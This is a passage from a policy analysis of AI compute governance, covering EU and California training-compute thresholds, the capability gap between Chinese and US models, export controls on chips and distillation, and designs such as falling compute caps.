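| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

Generating synthetic data can add significantly to total training compute. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a developer has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the rest of its training, generating the data brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold.

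The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also cover companies that modify someone else's model. A company takes on the legal duties of a model's provider if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Caparelli Piochi. Another company could use 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of that, on further reinforcement learning without becoming the model's provider.

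R1 is below the EU threshold for systemic risk, though it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. The AI Act lets EU officials designate such a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. Developers of designated models and of models above the threshold have to consider inference compute when they assess risks. A model that officials do not designate can stay below the threshold no matter how much inference its users buy.

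AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, make this gap more important. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of a cybersecurity agent that repeatedly tests for weaknesses and looks up newly published ones. Its underlying model might appear safe in a test that allows only one short answer. A single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model. With the small model in the cost example, a task of 500 long answers would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in training. A company could run all of these tasks without training another model.

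California's law covers some internal use. It requires the largest developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. But the law counts only models above a compute threshold as frontier models, and many of the strongest recent models may fall below it.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that refers to a clarification on social media.

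Most of these models are therefore below California's threshold, even though the law was meant to cover the most advanced AI. Anthropic may still have duties under the law, because one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic used more than 10^26 FLOP for its largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

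Kaplan's statement is less informative about the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of California's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold but above the EU's. The number of Claude models below both thresholds is unknown.

This is partly because algorithms have improved, so a given capability takes less compute each year. Reinforcement learning has also produced large gains without changing the main training run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

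The index scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences may not mean much. The 12-point difference between the OpenAI models is better evidence that later training and reasoning can outweigh a better main training run. However, legal thresholds already count reinforcement learning, so they miss the gain only when it comes from a small amount of training compute or from longer answers after release.

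A limit on pre-training loss alone would be easier to get around. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warned that such a limit could encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which might create risks of its own.

Nesov gives an example of how a fixed compute threshold can stop covering models of a given capability as training methods improve. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP. The training compute and the efficiency gain are both guesses, but the reasoning applies to any fixed threshold.

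### Whether thresholds changed how developers train

There is no public evidence that any developer shrank a training run or shifted compute from training to inference because of a legal threshold. DeepSeek had good reason to save compute because export controls limited its supply of chips. OpenAI released o1 before SB 53 existed and almost a year before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The US reporting threshold was already in force when o1 came out, but it gave developers little reason to redesign a model.

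A simpler explanation for the shift to computation at the time of use is that it improves performance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. April 2024 is five months before o1's release, so reasoning models cannot explain the whole increase unless the estimated date is somewhat early. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. Progress on that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024, closer to o1's release.

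Developers' choices about model size also suggest that they are not trying to avoid thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends, while developers have trained them on more text than it recommends. This reduces the compute needed for each answer but uses more training compute than necessary to reach a given pre-training loss. A company trying to stay below a threshold would try to use less training compute, even if each answer then required more. Similarly, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, which brought the total to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, 20 times the EU threshold.

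The shift towards inference therefore seems to have come from better returns rather than from law, which is unsurprising because the existing thresholds cost large developers little. California may further reduce the incentive to stay below its threshold, since in November 2026 its officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

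Better data could reveal a smaller response. Economists studying taxes check whether unusually many people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Researchers could similarly check whether training runs cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates are too imprecise for this, as Anthropic's disclosure showed, so researchers would need developers' own records.

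## Measured capability gaps and company reports of delay

A developer can lose some inputs, such as chips, algorithms or inference compute, without ending up with a much weaker model, so comparing the models themselves is a more direct way to judge the restrictions. Analysts usually report a capability gap, the number of months by which one group's best models trail another's on the same tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Other recent estimates range from two to ten months.

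Many of these studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI found that the capability gap between the two closely resembles the gap between Chinese and American models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed.

### How to calculate a gap in months

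Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the leading US model last scored the same or lower, counting differences of less than one point as ties. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 that April, so by the end of December the gap was about eight and a half months.

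By this method, the gap averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months. It was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat the original GPT-4.

A gap calculated this way grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. An estimate made on the day of such a release will therefore be lower than an average over several months.

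Estimates of the lag also depend on how analysts treat the time between US releases. Suppose the best US model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in December. The Chinese model is 5 months behind counting from July and 11 months behind counting from January. A straight line between the two US models reaches 105 in April, which gives a lag of 8 months. scaling01 prefers fitted lines for this reason in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Epoch AI in effect counts from the later US release, so it probably underestimates the lag slightly.

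The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. At the top of that range, the model would have tied with the best American model of 2025, and at the bottom it would have been at least 11 months behind.

Most series show a smaller gap in 2026 than in early 2024, but they differ on how the gap changed in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap peaking at nearly 10 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and falling to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* instead finds the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Both could be right, since one release as strong as R1 can close most of a gap. A trend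 drawn between two dates therefore depends heavily on the dates chosen.

### Different results for the same models

The choice of tests affects the measured gap even more than the method of counting does. In 2026, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the same two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI reported its results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and AISI reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The table compares these results with the gaps in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

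| Test | Gap for GLM-5.2 | Gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 6 months | 8 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | 4 months | – |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks ahead of GLM-5.2 on the first measure and behind it on every other measure that covers both. One likely reason is that CAISI included tests whose questions developers had never seen. On one of these, PortBench, models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On three public mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 was within about two percentage points of both of those models.

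The mathematics tests are now too easy to separate the models, since all three scored above 95%. Developers can also tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by training on text that contains the questions. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private figures are probably more accurate, though private tests may happen to measure skills in which American companies have invested more.

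Cybersecurity has the most detailed results. The gap AISI measured for open models narrowed from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months in 2026. GLM-5.2 did worst on long tasks, such as a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. In October 2026, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

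A model can also be near the top in one skill and far behind in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 at building web pages and other visible parts of software, in rankings by the evaluator Arena. But when the two government institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to exploit software flaws, it was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI warned that its cybersecurity score for Kimi K3 was less certain than its scores for other models because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

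### What a gap in months leaves out

Public comparisons date a model from its release. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its models immediately, the real gap between the two companies is four months larger than the measured one. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders rarely know how long either side waits before release.

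The same number of months can also represent different amounts of ability. In 2026 the average four-month gap equaled 8 points on Epoch AI's index. In 2025 the best American score rose by about 7 points in the seven months between o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so at that pace 8 points would have been a gap of nearly eight months. If Epoch AI kept its index's scale unchanged, Chinese models could therefore be fewer months behind than in 2025 without being any closer in ability.

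Benchmarks normally test one copy of a model, so they barely reveal a shortage of inference compute. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek limited daily use by non-paying users, cut off long conversations and capped input length to save computing power. These limits would not lower DeepSeek's benchmark scores, but they would matter a great deal to a company that wanted to run a million AI agents. Cheap models reduce the problem. At advertised prices, AISI's long attack simulation cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. However, prices are an imperfect guide to the compute used, and DeepSeek still had to ration its service.

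The size of a capability gap is also a poor guide to whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind, but Epoch AI found that it could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Two explanations for a small gap

Critics of the controls can point to a gap of a few months as proof that the controls failed. Supporters can reply that without them there would be no gap, or that China would lead. Benchmark scores cannot settle this, because both sides accept the scores and disagree about what would have happened without the controls.

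Chinese developers trail US developers by much more in compute than in capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI also estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, released in August 2025, about 16 times its estimate of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that difference should put Moonshot about 14 months behind, but Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind on Epoch AI's index.

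If the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, is roughly right, something other than compute therefore offset about half of the expected delay. Distillation, published research and efficient engineering are the obvious candidates. But this figure doesn't measure how much of the controls' effect substitutes offset. Even without the controls, Moonshot would have trained on less compute than OpenAI, because it has far less money, and it would have learned from other companies' models and papers.

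Settling the argument would require comparing Chinese developers under the controls with the same developers without them, and nobody can observe the second case. Epoch AI's index doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison either, because it begins in January 2023, three months after the first controls.

Developers outside China with free access to chips are a possible stand-in for Chinese developers without restrictions. The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, and it scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, about four points less than DeepSeek-R1 had scored in January. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model of December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Access to chips evidently does not guarantee a small gap. These results fit the supporters' view slightly better, since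 Chinese developers who do this well with few chips might do better with more. But Amazon sells Ergo mainly on price, and Mistral is a small company, so neither is a close match for the leading Chinese developers.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and help from American models in doing research. They want to know whether China would catch up if American companies deliberately slowed down. A follower that depends on American models would have to slow down too, while one with mostly homegrown capability could keep going and overtake. Both might be four months behind today.

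### Closing several routes at once

Events in late 2026 offer a partial test of whether Chinese progress depends on smuggled chips, distillation and remote access. Parekh dates the US crackdown on chip smuggling to about a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic began to police distillation much more aggressively in September 2026, and the rule on remote access followed on 19 November. If Chinese progress depended on these routes, the capability gap should widen during 2027. If the gap does not widen, either Chinese developers can manage without the routes or the routes have stayed partly open.

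The changes all happened within about a year, so the size of the national gap alone won't show which one mattered, but comparing companies could. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres abroad and relied on it to train Kimi K3. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba have more hardware of their own in China, which makes them the best placed to cope, according to an analyst quoted in *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). A difference-in-differences study could test whether Moonshot and other exposed start-ups fall behind these companies after November 2026.

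That estimate would probably be too low, because the start-ups will now compete with the larger companies for the same domestic chips, so the rule harms both groups. DeepSeek already has to wait more than a year for the latest of these chips, the same analyst said. Researchers would also need to know how much each company had relied on distillation, since the safeguards may have affected the same start-ups most.

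It is too early for either test. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to obtain licences, and models released this winter will mostly have used computing power from before the rule, so the three-month figure for early December does not measure the rule's effect. Results from the first half of 2027 could overstate the rule's lasting effect, because new factories, redesigned models or other suppliers would not yet have had time to replace what developers lost.

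### What companies said after the rule

Chinese companies reported problems almost at once. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect training timelines for the next versions of its models, ABC News reported. The next day Alibaba said it was still assessing the rule, which could affect some of its data centre plans abroad. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centre expansion, according to Kok and colleagues. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance.

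The most specific claims come from anonymous Reuters sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They say Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects this to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh.

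Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report, so the delay so far is evidence about the distillation safeguards rather than the chip rule.

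Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is accurate, better design has already replaced some of the compute that a larger model would need. But Z.ai probably began work on the design well before November, so the rule can't have caused much of that work.

Tencent and Alibaba made their statements to investors, who would object if the companies hid a serious problem, so the direction of the effect is credible. Neither company gave a number, so the size of the effect can't be judged from these statements. Executives also benefit from warning investors early, because US restrictions are an easy explanation for a late product. But companies that want customers to trust them have good reason to play down a shortage, which makes their admissions more credible.

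The anonymous claims deserve more caution. A person close to Z.ai might rather blame a missed date on American safeguards than on mistakes in training. Moonshot's forecast depends on a complete loss of overseas computing power, but the US government can still grant licences. All these statements describe the first days of an adjustment that could take years.

### Forecasts of a nine-month gap

In October 2026, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about three to six months and could widen to nine, assuming American companies shut off distillation completely. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported these internal discussions, and Parekh summarises them. The estimate predates the November rule, so it does not include the loss of rented chips. Later coverage blurred this by connecting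 the nine months with export controls as well as the distillation crackdown, as in the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

A complete shutoff is a strong assumption. Chinese researchers say the newest American models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. These measures make distillation harder, but a developer could still collect answers through ordinary-looking accounts.

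There is also disagreement about how much harm losing distillation would do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Chinese companies could also pay human experts for similar data, though this would be slower and more expensive. On this view, losing distillation would raise costs more than it lowered capability. However, reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so a developer that had also lost access to rented chips would find this substitute harder to use. Losing both could therefore do more damage than separate estimates suggest.

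The difference in compute gives a rough estimate of the effect of losing chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calculates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times China's compute to 12 times. At the same tenfold growth rate as before, halving China's relative compute adds about three and a half months to the gap. Adding that to today's three to six months gives roughly seven to ten months, even if distillation continues. If China fully lost both the chips and distillation, the gap could pass nine months and approach a year. This calculation treats all compute as equally useful for training and ignores new substitutes, so it is better used as a check on the DeepSeek forecast than as a separate forecast.

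Slower releases could produce a similar figure. Suppose a developer launches every model three months behind the leader. With six months between releases, its gap rises from three months to nine before the next launch and averages six. With 12 months between releases, it rises to 15 and averages nine. Moonshot's average gap could therefore widen by three months even if each new model were as competitive on release as the last. China's overall gap would widen less, because other companies would release models between Moonshot's releases.

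A gap of about nine months in late 2027 is therefore plausible, but it would not by itself show that the new restrictions worked. American companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research, and if this speeds them up more than their Chinese rivals, the gap will widen regardless of the restrictions.

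## Designing restrictions that allow for substitution

A nine-month gap could mean success or failure, depending on what a government wanted from its restrictions and what it expected to happen without them. Before a rule takes effect, officials can set its goal, forecast what would happen without it, and estimate how much of the lost compute developers will replace.

### Estimating substitution in advance

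The estimate starts from a goal that names a developer or country, an outcome and a date. BIS (2026) described its remote-access rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A government could fully achieve that without slowing Chinese AI at all. A more useful goal would be for the best Chinese model at the end of 2027 to trail the best American one by three months more than it would have without the rule. According to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, critics of broad controls complain that the security gains are neither clearly defined nor measurable, and a goal like this would address that complaint.

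Officials can then list the substitutes and estimate how much compute each could supply by the chosen date. Suppose the remote-access rule ends all rentals, about 1 million H100e, and officials want to know how much of that compute China could replace within a year.

| Substitute | Possible supply within a year | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| H200s already in Hong Kong | Up to 600,000 H100e | Beijing's approval |
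| Additional smuggling | 96,000 H100e | Enforcement in Southeast Asia |
| Additional Huawei output | 88,000 H100e | Memory |

The first figure comes from a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so each H200 counts as one H100e. The other two figures assume that smuggling grows by 20% from its 2025 level and that Huawei produces 10% more because of the rule. Together the three substitutes would give an offset share of 78%, or 18% without the H200s. The H200s belong in the calculation only if Beijing releases them because of the rule.

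The figure of 600,000 is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. In mid-July, a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high. With 80,000 chips, the offset share would be 26%. Officials would therefore learn more from counting the chips in Hong Kong than from refining their forecast of Huawei's output.

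Designers of restrictions can easily overlook a substitute. In October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Those orders came before the remote-access rule, so they don't offset its effect, but further orders could.

Officials should write down which observations would show that the rule had failed. Grey-market prices are useful because they respond within weeks. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If that price halved during 2027 without large legal imports, a substitute would probably have appeared, although weaker demand or better chips could also explain the drop. Officials could add a measure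 of capability, such as the gap on tests that developers have not seen, and publish a forecast of what that gap would be without the rule. Without that forecast, supporters can credit the rule with any gap, and opponents can call the rule a failure if the gap is small.

### Controlling machines and memory before chips

A control stays effective longest when it covers something that few companies make and others need years to copy. Chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fit this description better than finished chips. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress recommended enforcing the memory controls more strictly and barring all exports to China of immersion lithography machines, the deep-ultraviolet tools that Chinese factories need for advanced chips.

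IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor dies in 2025. It assumed that 60% of the dies for American chips worked but only 12.5% of Chinese ones, which raised the ratio to between 170 and 180 for working dies. If 35% of Chinese dies worked, the ratio would be about 60. Even that would be a large lead, and memory limits Chinese output further.

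*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives another reason to control chipmaking equipment. A handful of factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments that later wanted to monitor or limit AI development could track new chips there. Barnett, who works at MIRI, would let the equipment spread only to countries likely to accept such monitoring.

A ban on new chipmaking machines doesn't affect those already installed, which can make chips for years. Restricting finished chips therefore matters more for slowing a rival over the next two years, while equipment controls become more important over five or ten. Immersion machines also make ordinary chips, so a complete ban would harm many companies that have nothing to do with AI. It would also give China more reason to build its own machines, after which the control would have little effect.

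### Acting with allied suppliers

Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make much of the equipment and memory that China needs, so an American ban alone may only change who sells them. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that other exporters' sales of restricted equipment to China rose by two thirds after the US rules. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* makes the same criticism of US controls in general, which have usually been stricter than those of Europe and Asia.

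*Decoupling Risks*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, estimates who would benefit if the United States acted alone on a much larger scale. It assumes that American companies lose all their chip sales to China, worth about $77 billion in the first year, and divides this revenue among their competitors according to their 2022 market shares. Chinese companies gain only $9 billion, while companies elsewhere gain $68 billion. Market shares from 2022 are a crude guide to who could expand production, but the result suggests that China would initially replace American chips mostly with other foreign ones.

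ITIF also assumed that Washington would not use the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Washington already applies that rule to advanced AI chips, and the November 2026 regulation kept the rule's worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster. The United States therefore depends less on its allies' consent to control AI chips than to control ordinary chips.

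Joint action takes time to negotiate, and Chinese buyers have used such delays to order years' worth of machines. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a common starting date before they announce anything. It is harder to persuade an ally to give up its companies' sales for a goal that Washington chose, especially if Washington later loosens its controls, as it did with the H200.

### Closing several routes together

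A small amount of smuggling can undo much of an export control's effect when the restricted country makes few chips itself. IFP calculated the effect for 2026. It assumed that American companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, with 75% going to US customers, and that China would make the equivalent of 167,000. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China. If smugglers diverted 4% of American output, China would gain another 276,000, more than its own production, and the ratio would fall to about 12. Stopping legal exports while ignoring smuggling would therefore give up more than 60% of the possible advantage.

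The November 2026 rule dealt with remote access, smuggling and foreign chip factories together. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before comments are taken, and set a comment deadline of 19 January 2027. Buyers had much less warning than they had before the December 2024 memory controls, which set off a rush to stockpile.

Because the rule takes effect so quickly, companies can point out mistakes only after it has begun to affect them. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre projects as "contestable", so disputes are likely. Closing every route at once also makes it difficult to learn which closure mattered, so the government may keep an expensive measure that contributes little. If officials close the routes one at a time, they get better evidence but let developers move to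 the next route. When the goal is a short delay, closing them together is probably better, because smugglers and data-centre companies can respond within months. For a restriction meant to last ten years, it would be worth starting some measures at different times in different countries to compare the results.

### A cap that falls each year

A fixed training cap becomes looser as methods improve. To hold the capability of newly trained models constant, the cap has to fall as fast as the compute they need:

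cap after *t* years = starting cap / (*g*^*t* × *m*)

Here *g* is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, and *m* is any one-off gain from using more inference. Suppose a government sets a cap of 10^26 FLOP and wants to hold capability fixed for two years. If *g* is 3, the cap has to fall by a factor of nine. If developers also get a tenfold gain from inference (*m* = 10), it has to fall by another factor of ten.

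| Yearly fall in required compute | Cap after two years | Cap with a tenfold gain from inference |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Estimates of the yearly rate of progress cover the range from threefold to sixfold. The cap would fall by 24% each quarter at the threefold rate and by 36% at the sixfold rate. If a government planned for threefold progress and the true rate was sixfold, developers at the cap would have four times the intended effective compute after two years.

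A lower cap is also harder to enforce, because smaller groups of chips can break it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, less than seven months to perform 2.8 × 10^23, and about three weeks to perform 2.8 × 10^22. Inspectors who began by watching large data centres would soon have to look for machines that fit in a small office.

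The table is only a rough guide, because past progress depended partly on scale. The largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, from the Transformer and from Chinchilla scaling, appeared mainly in large training runs. Under a falling cap, every developer would have to work at ever smaller scales, where efficiency might improve more slowly than the historical average, making the schedule stricter than necessary. But developers who could no longer build larger models would put more effort into improving small ones, and newer training data has already helped small models a great deal. Nobody has observed progress under a falling cap, so a government would have to keep measuring what models at the limit can do and adjust the schedule.

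The schedule also doesn't apply to existing models, so anyone can keep using an open-weight model trained before the cap, and can improve it with further training unless a separate limit covers such training.

A compute threshold that triggers duties may need to rise over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, because leading developers' training compute keeps growing. Raising the threshold makes sense if the purpose is to cover only the few largest developers, since a fixed threshold would eventually cover many ordinary ones. It makes less sense if the purpose is to cover every model above a certain capability level, because reaching that level takes less compute each year. A legislature needs to choose between these purposes before it can tell whether its threshold should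 rise or fall.

### Testing models and regulating developers

A rule could avoid some of these calculations by limiting what models can do instead of how much compute is used to train them. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a rule but point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Tests can find a dangerous ability only once the model exists. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which is easy to copy. Nobody can reliably prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

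Capability tests therefore work better as a condition of release than as a limit on what developers create. A weak score may also mean only that the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities. Scher and colleagues would combine compute thresholds with capability tests. Inspectors would approve training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, examine intermediate versions of the model and order a pause if they found worrying abilities. A domestic law could similarly use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, then base the heavier duties on the results.

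Another option is to attach legal duties to any company that uses more than a set amount of compute for research and development in a year, whatever the size of its individual models. At the companies Denain and Wu examined, the final training runs of released models account for only a small part of this total. A developer that split one large run into several smaller ones, or moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, would still be covered. This approach would fit a company like Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models below California's threshold.

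A developer-based rule would not cover a small company that distilled a strong model cheaply or modified someone else's. It would also burden a large company whose models were all harmless, unless the duties varied with each model's risks. Companies could split into affiliates to stay below the limit, so the law would have to apply the limit to the whole corporate group. The remote-access rule already takes ultimate parent companies into account.

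### Counting inference

Since developers can replace some training with longer answers, a rule could count inference compute too. But a company's total inference compute mostly reflects how many people use its service. At the earlier estimate of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per answer, a service that gives a billion answers a day uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP and would reach the EU threshold in five days. A research group could use far less compute to get a few answers that mattered much more.

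Counting the compute spent on a single task would be more useful, but a regulator would need to know which answers belonged to the same task, and a customer could divide the task among several accounts. Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference if models become dangerous enough to require it: detecting forbidden kinds of work, or verifying that chips run only approved models. Either could extend to clusters of a few chips, with serious consequences for privacy and cost.

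For most purposes, a regulator can account for inference when it tests a model. It could require developers to run each test with ten or a hundred times the normal inference budget and report how scores change as the budget grows. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the model's limit has not been reached, and the regulator should allow a margin for users who can spend more money or time. This approach costs more than ordinary testing and cannot cover every way of using a model, but it doesn't require monitoring customers.

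### Review and expiry dates

The numbers in these rules will all become outdated, so a good rule specifies when someone must check them. The EU's AI Act lets officials update its threshold but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for doing so. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is more precise. The head of its technical body could change the training limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

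A rule that ends on a known date lets developers prepare for that date. If a cap will lapse in two years, a company can buy chips and design a large model before then, and start training the day after the cap lapses. Rivals abroad can also postpone expensive investments in domestic chips if they expect to import again soon, though that may be an advantage for Washington. Officials can make the date less important by also requiring a review after specific events, such as a model below the threshold matching the models the rule was meant to cover.

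Whether a restriction expires or continues when officials do nothing matters more than how often they meet. Expiry is a sensible default when a restriction is costly and its benefits are uncertain, because supporters must then produce evidence to renew it. When a mistake could be irreversible, it is safer for the restriction to continue unless officials vote to end it.

Reviews also need trustworthy compute figures. Ansari found that the EU, US and British approaches all relied on developers to report their own compute. Chips that securely count their operations would provide a check, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A government that adopted a falling cap today would have to rely on other evidence, such as inspections and cloud companies' billing records, for at least five and a half years.

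### Restricting algorithmic research

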